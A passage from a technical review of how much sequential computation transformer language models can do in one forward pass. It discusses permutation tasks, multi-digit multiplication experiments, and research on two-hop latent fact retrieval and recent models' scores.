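To write the shortest solution, a network must identify which quantities the answer depends on before it writes the first line. This requires searching backward from the question, much like finding which points in a graph can reach a goal. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on the vectors inside a 20-layer network to test whether they already encoded which quantities were necessary. Classifiers on early layers were accurate only for quantities one or two links from the question, while those on later layers were accurate for more distant ones. By the end of the problem, and even before the question appeared, the vectors also encoded which quantities depended on which, including quantities the solution would not need.

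The shallow network's lower score when the question came last fits this account, since it had to work out dependencies without knowing which ones would matter. But the results do not imply that each extra link needs a layer. Among the larger networks, average accuracy across all the tests rose from 68.6% with 4 layers to 91.3% with 8, but only to 94.7% with 20. Ye and colleagues warn that one layer may carry out several steps, and that a network would need less depth if its training solutions also included the steps of the backward search.

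Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small language models from scratch on questions that chained two, three or four facts. The models could learn to answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. Two to four facts is a short range for telling linear growth from logarithmic growth. The data requirement is a separate obstacle, which more layers would not necessarily remove.

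### The permutation problem in words

*Ceiling of a Task* tested whether the A5 results carry over to large models by putting the problem into words for the open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The 60 even permutations became named orientations of an object. Each prompt contained a starting orientation, a list of rotations, and a table showing where each rotation takes the object from every orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and were tested on 200 problems of each length.

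These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning and with filler of the same length in its place:

| Group | 4 rotations: reasoning / filler | 8 rotations: reasoning / filler | 16 rotations: reasoning / filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| A4 × Z5 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Adding modulo 60 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

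With filler, accuracy is at chance, as the theorem predicts for long A5 products. But accuracy drops just as much for the two groups whose ceiling is 100%, and it does so with only four rotations, which take at most four sequential table lookups. The researchers had expected almost no drop on the solvable groups and none on a task of counting marked items in a text, where filler reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.17 at the longest length. So the drop at four rotations is not evidence that the A5 problem exceeded the model's depth.

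Toy networks are good for showing that something is possible, such as learning to double a search's reach with every layer, and for separating depth from other causes when the ceiling is known. Their numbers do not carry over to large models. A four-layer network with a token for every permutation and guidance at every position tracked about 30 steps in one pass, while a model with 32 billion weights failed at four steps when the same problem was presented as a page of tables. On some tasks, a large model might instead do better than toy networks, because it has far more layers and may have learned useful methods from other material. Most failures of toy networks are also weak evidence about large models, because those failures may depend on the training data, the targets or the length of training.

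A more direct test is to add depth to a pretrained model and see which tasks improve. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses a language model whose 24 layers can run repeatedly on their own output, trained to choose among given options. In one task, the model read a chain of statements such as "Ben says that Bert lies" and decided whether the last speaker tells the truth. After training on chains of up to 8 steps, the model with eight loops was right on 72.6% of chains of 9 to 16 steps. A single-pass model with three times as many weights, trained on the same data, scored 50.0%, which is chance level.

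The results are good evidence that repeating layers helps on longer chains, but they don't show that a single pass cannot solve them. Once the statements are in order, the answer depends only on whether the number of "lies" is odd or even, which one layer can compute. Compared with a single-pass model of the same shape, repeating layers raised accuracy by 17.6 points on knowledge questions and 15.1 points on multi-step reasoning, so long chains of steps are unlikely to be the only reason it helps.

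## Multi-digit multiplication

Multiplying two whole numbers is in TC0, so the TC0 limit on a single pass does not rule it out, however long the numbers are. This is true even though long multiplication takes dozens of steps that seem to need a fixed order, because each column needs the carry from the one before. When a model gets a product wrong, the cause may be how the digits are laid out, how the model was trained, or too few layers in that network.

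### Column sums and carries

To multiply 4,729 by 6,358, we can number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ = 9, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 7 and a₃ = 4, while b₀ = 8, b₁ = 5, b₂ = 3 and b₃ = 6. The product of aᵢ and bⱼ belongs in column i + j of the answer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) describes the calculation with one quantity per column, the running sum, which is the total of the column's products plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the remaining digits carry to the next column.

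| Column | Products | Their total | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9×8 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| 1 | 9×5 + 2×8 | 61 | 7 | 68 | 8 |
| 2 | 9×3 + 2×5 + 7×8 | 93 | 6 | 99 | 9 |
| 3 | 9×6 + 2×3 + 7×5 + 4×8 | 127 | 9 | 136 | 6 |
| 4 | 2×6 + 7×3 + 4×5 | 53 | 13 | 66 | 6 |
| 5 | 7×6 + 4×3 | 54 | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 4×6 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The product of 4,729 and 6,358 is 30,066,982. Its units digit depends on two of the eight input digits, its tens digit on four, its hundreds digit on six, and every higher digit on all eight. The thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products, counting those that reach it through carries, and the ten-thousands digit depends on thirteen. Changing 4,729 to 4,739 gives 30,130,562, which differs from the original product in five of its eight digits.

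The leading digits also depend on the whole input, but a rough estimate usually finds them. Rounding the factors to 47 and 64 gives 3,008, so the answer begins with 30. Such an estimate doesn't determine the middle digits. If a network leaves out just the 2×3 in column 3, the running sum is 130 and the digit is 0 instead of 6.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured how well each part of the input predicts each part of the answer. The first digit of a product correlates strongly with the first digits of the factors, and the last digit depends only on their last digits. The models they tested had learned both patterns, so a partly correct answer is weak evidence that a model has carried out the multiplication.

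### Failures in 2023 and now

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. To rule out insufficient training as the cause, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of numbers with up to three digits. It was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Neither continuing for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000, nor training on worked solutions helped with the larger sizes.

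Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method. They also argued that errors compound. If each of n steps goes wrong independently with probability ε, all of them are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, a hundred steps succeed 37% of the time. This argument applies to any method that makes mistakes, however deep the network, but the result depends heavily on ε. At 0.01%, a hundred steps succeed 99% of the time. Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can express all the tasks in their study. Their GPT-3 experiment tested whether a model could extend a method to longer numbers, which is harder than multiplying numbers of a size it was trained on.

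*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit by four-digit products right when it answered directly and 77% when it wrote out its steps. Recent models do much better at answering directly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 of them this way on products of the same size and found accuracies from 31.5% to 99.3%, though they warn against ranking the models by these figures.

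With larger numbers, models still rely on long written reasoning unless they can run a calculator or code. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models that wrote little or no reasoning did extremely well at addition but very poorly at multiplication. The models that did well used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

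In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) relate accuracy to a measure of difficulty they call arithmetic load, the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of non-zero digits. A four-by-four product without zeros has a load of 8 × 8 = 64. From curves fitted to results on typed problems, they estimate that accuracy falls to 50% at a load of about 53 for GPT-4o and about 70 for GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to make them only at around 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers with a couple of zeros. It also produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. These figures therefore reflect both arithmetic skill and how much a model writes, so they are weak evidence of what it can compute in one pass.

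### Training with steps that gradually disappear

Deng and colleagues asked whether a network could learn the written method and then answer without writing out the steps. In implicit chain-of-thought training, the network first learns to produce the intermediate steps before the answer. The trainer then deletes the steps from the left, a few tokens at a time, and continues training after each deletion until only the question and answer remain.

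For 12 × 34, the steps are 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360. Deng and colleagues write every number with its units digit first, so the network initially produces "8 4 + 0 6 3" before the answer, "8 0 4". It then learns to answer without the first 8, then without the first 8 and the 4, and so on. For nine-digit factors, the steps take up 246 tokens. Deleting eight tokens in each round of training removes them all in 31 rounds.

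They applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 117 million weights, using 808,000 training examples for each problem size. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Training of GPT-2 Small | 4×4 digits | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps gradually removed, none written in the test | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps written out in the test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

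The procedure was fragile. Deleting sixteen tokens per round instead of eight made training fail on seven-digit factors. Deleting from the right end of the steps worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the last steps are harder to absorb because they depend on all the earlier ones and the network has only a few positions left to compute them. On nine-digit factors, one run succeeded while another that differed only in its random starting point failed.

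GPT-2 Small could not learn to do all the steps internally for eleven-digit factors. When it wrote out only some of them, it still exceeded 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as when it wrote them all. The method also gave only part of the benefit of written reasoning on school word problems. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, scored 38% on GSM8K after training on answers alone, 51% after training that gradually removed the written steps, and 68% when it wrote the steps out.

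Other groups have improved direct multiplication without training a network to internalize written steps. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights trained on a mix of shorter and longer problems, which reached 95% on four-digit factors and 90% on five-digit factors without written steps. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 Small to find products of up to 14 digits using a similar mix of easy and hard examples.

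### How a two-layer network multiplies

The smallest network Bai and colleagues found that could learn four-by-four-digit multiplication, when intermediate steps were gradually removed during training, had two layers with four attention heads each. Trained from scratch on 80,800 examples, about one in a thousand of the possible pairs of four-digit numbers, it answered all 1,000 test problems correctly. An identical network trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. Its accuracy did not change after 60 rounds of training. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

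Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network works. Each head in the first layer attends mainly to two digits at a time, one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at the current position, which they call caching. The second layer then retrieves the stored information needed to compute a particular answer digit.

The hundreds digit in the example above depends on the products 7×8, 2×5 and 9×3, along with the carry from the columns to the right. When the first layer reads the 8 of the second factor, it stores the pair 7 and 8 at that position. When it reads the 3, one head stores the pair 2 and 5 and another stores 9 and 3. The pairs 2 and 8, and 9 and 5, which matter for the carry, are stored at the position of the answer's units digit. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attend to these positions and combine the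 information in one vector. The pattern is a small tree, as in the shallow method for multiplying permutations, with a depth of two layers.

Because attention adds vectors, a first-layer head stores a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit, rather than the digits' product. Each of the 100 possible digit pairs generally gives a different sum, so later parts of the network can recover the pair from it.

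Two tests support this account. In the first, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the successful network, each answer digit responded to the input digits it should depend on, but in the ordinary network the middle answer digits did not respond to many of the digits they should depend on. In the second, they fitted a linear formula to predict the running sum from the vectors in the last layer. The formula was much more accurate for the successful network.

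In the successful network's last layer, the vectors for the ten digits also lie near the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports a related pattern in the mistakes of small language models on 16,991 products. When small Qwen models got a digit wrong in the lower columns, the wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one. In the higher columns, the errors were more often carries off by one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

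The network can also use the digits it has already written, because it writes the units digit first and runs a new pass for each later digit. In the example, if it has just written a 6 in column 3, it can use that digit to find the carry into column 4. The products in column 3 add up to 127, so the carry into that column must have ended in 9. The products in column 2 add up to 93, which limits the carry out of column 2 to between 9 and 11, so it was 9. The running sum in column 3 was therefore 136, and the carry into column 4 is 13. A network could work this out from two neighbouring columns and one written digit, without following the carry all the way from the units. A model that writes the leading digit first, as in an ordinary conversation, has no earlier digits to use and may need every carry before it writes anything.

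### Why ordinary training stops short

Bai and colleagues also tracked the ordinary network's progress on each digit. It learned the answer's last two digits and its first digit almost immediately, and the hundreds digit later. It never learned the four digits in between, columns 3 to 6. All the remaining error came from those digits, so further training could only reduce the error by correcting them, but the error stopped falling.

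A likely reason is that learning one more of the necessary links barely reduces the error until all of them are in place. A network that combines nine of the ten products that determine column 3 still gets a nearly useless last digit, because the missing product can shift the total by anything from 0 to 81. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that each have to reduce the error, so it has little to guide it.

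To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues also trained two attention heads in the network's second layer to predict the running sum for each column while the network learned to predict the answer digits. For 4,729 × 6,358, these sums would be 72, 68, 99, 136, 66, 60, 30 and 3. The training loss was the usual error on the answer plus a multiple of the squared error on these predictions. The two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing a worked solution. It learned the outer digits first, as before, and then worked inwards, finishing with column 5.

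This is good evidence that the ordinary network had enough capacity but lacked guidance. The approach is not a general remedy, because the trainer has to know which intermediate quantity matters and calculate it for every example. Bai and colleagues say their fix is specific to multiplication.

### A cellular automaton that is exact at any tested length

All of these networks work only for numbers of about the size they trained on. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a network that extends to far longer numbers and challenges the idea that multiplication is hard because distant digits have to interact. Wei calls this difficulty a "mirage" that comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of steps.

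Wei represents the multiplication of two n-bit binary numbers as a grid with 2n rows and n columns. In the upper half, the cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. The lower half starts at zero. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left, so products that belong to the same binary place arrive in the same cell of the first column. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by two and carries the rest to the cell below.

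For 5 × 7, the products arriving in the first column add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting with the units. The cell holding 2 changes to 0 and passes a carry of 1 to the next cell, which then also holds 2. The carrying continues until the column reads 100011, which is 35 in binary. The whole calculation takes six steps.

The network that learned this rule has 321 weights. At each step it updates a cell from the three-by-three block centered on it, then rounds the result to a whole number so that small errors cannot build up. Wei trained it for 15 seconds on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then got every test product right at every length up to 4,096 bits, including 50 random pairs at 4,096 bits, whose products have up to 2,467 decimal digits.

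The set-up makes the task easier in two ways. The starting grid already contains every partial product, aligned with its place in the answer, so the network only has to learn to add with carries. Wei also trained it on the correct next state for many intermediate states, generated with the true rule, which is stronger guidance than the running sums that Bai and colleagues supplied. Wei acknowledges that the results cover only binary numbers, though he expects decimal carries to complicate the encoding without making the rule less local.

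Wei gave the same grid and training to five other networks, including three transformers with 6,625 weights each. All five predicted single steps perfectly in training but failed when they had to apply their rule repeatedly on larger grids, so the layout alone was not enough. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention spreading its weight over all the cells, which makes the weights that suit a small grid wrong for a large one. The comparison shows that a local rule suits repeated use at any size, but it does not test whether a transformer could go from the grid to the answer in one pass.

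The automaton also needs more steps for longer numbers: 18 for 16 bits, 1,032 for 1,024 bits and 4,106 for 4,096 bits. Each step runs the network again, and the 4,096-bit products are exact because the computation can be thousands of layers deep. Those 4,106 steps over a grid of 33.6 million cells take about 138 billion cell updates. Wei does not claim that the automaton is faster than a transformer.

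The rule takes many steps because it is local. A value in the last column of a 4,096-bit grid moves one column per step, so it takes 4,095 steps to reach the first. Attention can fetch it in one layer, and adding two numbers is in AC0, so a shallow circuit does not have to pass carries from cell to cell. Distant digits still have to interact in Wei's version, through a long series of short moves. Wei argues that such step-by-step travel does not count as long-range dependency. Under that definition the dependency disappears, but the number of sequential steps grows.

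### Representation, training or depth

The experiments distinguish between the three explanations fairly well for four-digit factors. None of the networks in the table wrote intermediate steps when tested. The first six read and wrote numbers starting with the units digit.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on 4×4 products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers (Bai and colleagues) | Answers only | About 1% |
| 12 layers (Bai and colleagues) | Answers only | About 1% |
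| 2 layers (Bai and colleagues) | Answers and running sums | 99% |
| 2 layers (Bai and colleagues) | Steps gradually removed | 100% |
| 12 layers (GPT-2 Small) | Answers only | 29% |
| 12 layers (GPT-2 Small) | Steps gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 billion weights (MathGLM) | Answers only, mixed lengths | 95% |

The two-layer networks that succeeded had the same design and digit order as the one that failed, so the difference came from training rather than depth or representation. Training also explains why networks missed a shallow solution for the A4 × Z5 products. The gap between 1% and 29% for two 12-layer networks trained only on answers is consistent with this. GPT-2 Small had ten times as many examples and had already learned from ordinary text, but the experiments do not show which mattered.

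The way the numbers are written has its own effect on difficulty. Writing the units digit first lets each pass use the digits already written, and Wei's grid removes much of the work. Wei reports that Qiu and colleagues raised a transformer's accuracy on multiplying five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by changing the format, the network and the training together, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

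Depth may start to matter for longer numbers. GPT-2 Small failed to absorb all the steps for eleven-digit factors. This could be because 12 layers are too few, but also because of limited width or the instability that ruined one of the nine-digit runs. Deng and colleagues arranged the written steps as a tree, which needs fewer dependent steps, but the network still failed on eleven-digit factors. Comparing networks of different depths under the same training would help determine whether depth is the cause.

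## Two-hop questions answered without written steps

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon, who does not appear in the question, is the bridge entity. A model has to find him before it can look up his spouse, so this is about the shortest possible serial task. Peng and colleagues proved that one layer is not always enough for it but two are. Deployed models have dozens of layers.

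Models nevertheless often fail when they have to answer immediately. Ofir Press and co-authors introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it can answer separately. If a model can answer both parts of 80 questions but gets only 50 of the combined questions right, the gap is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap in that early work as considerable across many models and no smaller in larger ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) compares newer models with and without written steps and finds that the difference may be shrinking as models grow.

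### Right answers without two lookups

A correct answer does not prove that a model made both lookups. Yoko Ono's name appears near *Imagine* in many texts, so a model could connect the two directly without retrieving Lennon. It could also guess a famous name, or repeat an answer to the same question that appeared in its training text.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and screened them for guesses and direct associations. For the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they gave each model two shortened prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question for that model if either prompt produced Yoko Ono. This screening removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

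This kind of screening can't catch cases where a model memorised the answer to the whole question. Balesni and colleagues cite later work in which such answers account for much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions. They add that the size of the effect remains uncertain because it is so difficult to search an entire training corpus.

Researchers can also look for the two lookups inside the network. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, did this in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test for the first lookup, they took the vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated how strongly it pointed to the name Stevie Wonder. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or "singer" to "plagiarist".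 The original phrase pointed to Wonder more strongly than the changed one in about 70% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

For the second hop, they strengthened the signal for Wonder inside the network and checked whether the output moved closer to the model's answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 60% of cases, where chance is again 50%. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases. Two independent effects with those rates would coincide 42% of the time, so on average a successful first hop doesn't seem to have made the second more likely.

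The results varied widely by type of question. The prompts covered 52 types, such as "mother of a song's singer", and in up to 23% of the types both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. The evidence for the first hop grew stronger with model size, while the evidence for the second stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that their figures may understate how often models combine facts, because they looked for only one route through the network.

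### Tests with invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. They made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four existing models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training text contained both the single facts and two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the models were tested on the two-hop questions about those pairs.

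All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but they were at chance without written steps. For the two models whose error the researchers could measure throughout training, the error was about the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

Other versions of the experiment gave better results with Llama 3 8B:

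| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs | Above chance |
| First invented, second real | About 20% |

The same-document result is weaker evidence of two lookups, because training on both facts together can link Russ directly to Showing. The last row is the strongest evidence. There, the researchers taught the model only invented facts, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked about real properties of her favorite language, such as who created it. No earlier text could have linked this invented person to Scala's creator. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly would have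 given about 64% accuracy. It achieved a little under a third of that.

So a large model can combine two facts that it learned separately, but only unreliably, and not at all when it learned both through this kind of extra training. Balesni and colleagues did not explain why the results differed between invented and real facts, but research on where in the network each lookup happens suggests an explanation.

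### The bridge entity appears early, the answer later

Biran and colleagues located the two lookups by decoding vectors from inside the network. They took the vector at a given layer and position and inserted it into a different prompt, which listed names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector contained information about him. The table gives the average layer at which this decoding first worked on questions that the model answered correctly. They could decode the bridge entity at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" and the answer at the end of the original prompt.

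| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The method found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions, so models may sometimes reach the answer in another way. Balesni et al. report that Lindsey et al. found true two-hop pathways and shortcuts operating side by side in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

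If Lennon becomes identifiable at layer 9, only later layers can use that result to find Yoko Ono. A model that stores the fact about their marriage only in layers 3 to 7 could answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" but fail the two-hop question, because those layers have already run by the time it identifies Lennon.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model had answered incorrectly, copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the pass continue from there. This corrected up to 66% of the questions, a generous figure because a question counted as corrected if any of many pairs of layers produced the right answer. Copying the vector back gives the model both more layers to work with and renewed access to facts in the early layers. The result therefore fits the storage explanation, but a shortage of depth could also explain it.

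Biran and colleagues also report that in four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in later layers on questions the model got wrong, though the difference was only 0.2 layers in one of them. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier on those questions.

### Why the upper layers lack the second fact

Wang and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from scratch on 40,000 random facts, 20 about each of 2,000 made-up entities. The training data included every fact on its own and many two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own. After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions but at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the same 95%. With around 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

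On questions built from the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

The trained network worked in two stages. The layers up to layer 5 found the bridge entity from the first half of the question, and the layers above used it to find the answer. Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much each method has to store. The training data in this experiment contained 273,600 two-hop questions, or 7.2 for every fact that could appear in them. Memorising everything means storing those answers and the 40,000 facts, a total of 313,600 items. The two-stage method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network memorises first because that quickly lowers its error, and the training procedure's bias towards small weights then slowly favours the more compact method.

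Training doesn't reward storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers unless the fact is the second hop of some training question. The 5% of facts that appeared only on their own were therefore stored only in the lower layers. The same kind of network did succeed on unfamiliar combinations when the task was to compare two entities. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the same layers can do both.

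*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same setup to find out which of the two hops causes the failure. A fact was "practised" if it had appeared in two-hop training questions, and "isolated" if it had appeared in training only on its own.

| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Near-perfect accuracy |
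| Isolated | Practised | Large improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

Only the second fact determined whether the network could generalise. The first hop worked with isolated facts because the network came to represent an entity in much the same way whatever question led to it. Zhang and colleagues showed this by replacing the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with one for the same entity from a different fact. As training continued, the network increasingly gave the right answer after the swap.

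The second hop failed because learning single facts doesn't train the upper layers to start from a vector for Hay and retrieve her birthplace. When a network learns "Hay was born in Showing", its lower layers find Showing by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the final vector from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

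In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presenting entities and relations as vectors instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the two kinds of question the network had been failing, although it saw no two-hop questions about those facts. They also tried a looped design that ran the same four layers twice, which kept the depth at eight and raised accuracy on those two kinds of question to 97% and 84%.

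This may explain the results with invented facts. The fact about Scala's creator is real and probably appears in many contexts in the original training text, including some where it serves as a second hop. An invented fact about Hay appears only on its own. The 20% accuracy with a real second fact and the chance accuracy with an invented one match the second and fourth rows of the table. If this explanation is right, models should also fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

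One of their results shows that storing the facts in the right layers is not enough. They trained Llama 3 8B on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, so that the order was right for every question, but accuracy stayed at chance. If storage order were the only problem, random placement would have put about half the pairs in the right order and given around 50% accuracy. They suspect that a vector suited to producing the word "Hay" is not suited to looking up facts about Hay. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the upper layers in their experiments had to learn to use the bridge entity in the form the lower layers deliver.

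### The cost of each extra hop

A network that learns to answer two-hop questions does not automatically learn to answer three-hop ones. Yao and colleagues trained small networks to chain up to four facts in one pass and measured how many more training questions each extra hop required. Their larger dataset had 500 entities, 20 relations such as "instructor", and 20,000 two-hop training questions. To exceed 80% accuracy, the network needed 10 times as many questions for three hops and 100 times as many for four. On a smaller dataset with 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20.

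Models need more training questions as hops are added, seemingly because there are more ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 combinations for two hops, 8,000 for three and 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the original 20,000 training questions were enough. Training on two-hop questions first, then adding three-hop and four-hop ones, cut the number needed for four hops from 100 times the original to 5 times.

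The successful network found the bridge entities in order. Changing the first one mattered most at layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3. Yao and colleagues also prove that, if attention does not depend on which entity the question names, a network needs at least k/(8pdH) layers for k hops, where p is the precision in bits, d the vector length and H the number of heads. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, this bound requires a second layer only when the chain exceeds about 1.18 million hops. The layer-by-layer pattern in their network is evidence of what training finds, but the theorem does not show that four hops require this pattern.

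### Recent large models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested large models on chains of real facts. A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. He chose unrelated facts to make memorised answers unlikely, and question types with so many possible answers that the most common guess would be right less than 5% of the time. He also left out phrases such as "the 17th US president" because they are so closely tied to one person that a model hardly needs to look up who it is.

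The model had to answer immediately. In some tests the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question.

| Model | Two hops: no filler / filler | Three hops: no filler / filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% / 60% | 18% / 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% / 31% | 5% / 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. No model did clearly better than chance on four. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on the chains than its predecessor, Opus 4. It answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, so its compositionality gap for two hops was more than two-thirds. Newer models have come out since, but the drop from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 means they will not necessarily do better.

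The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because the model has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, limited the reply to 20 tokens and marked it wrong if the service returned any reasoning. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores at a bit under 10%.

Chaining facts is harder for a model than adding the same facts. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and posted two test questions on the forecasting site Manifold. The easier one asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. A model can look up both numbers at the same time. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts.

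The harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead, but the model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, and Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts. On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was the sum and 7.3% when it was the element's name, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%.

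Familiarity with the facts may matter too. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, as one would expect if a model stores common facts in more places. But Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, and Greenblatt has only a tentative explanation for the drop.

### A shortage of layers or a matter of storage

Most two-hop failures in large models probably do not come from a shortage of layers. The clearest evidence is a test in which Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the facts for each hop as tables in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75% of the four-hop ones in a single pass, so it has enough depth for two dependent lookups. Attention can read a table in the prompt from any layer, whereas a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that hold it.

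The gains from filler are also evidence against a simple depth limit. Fixed filler adds width but no layers, so Gemini 3 Pro was deep enough to answer the questions it got right only with filler. This doesn't show that it was deep enough to answer all the remaining questions.

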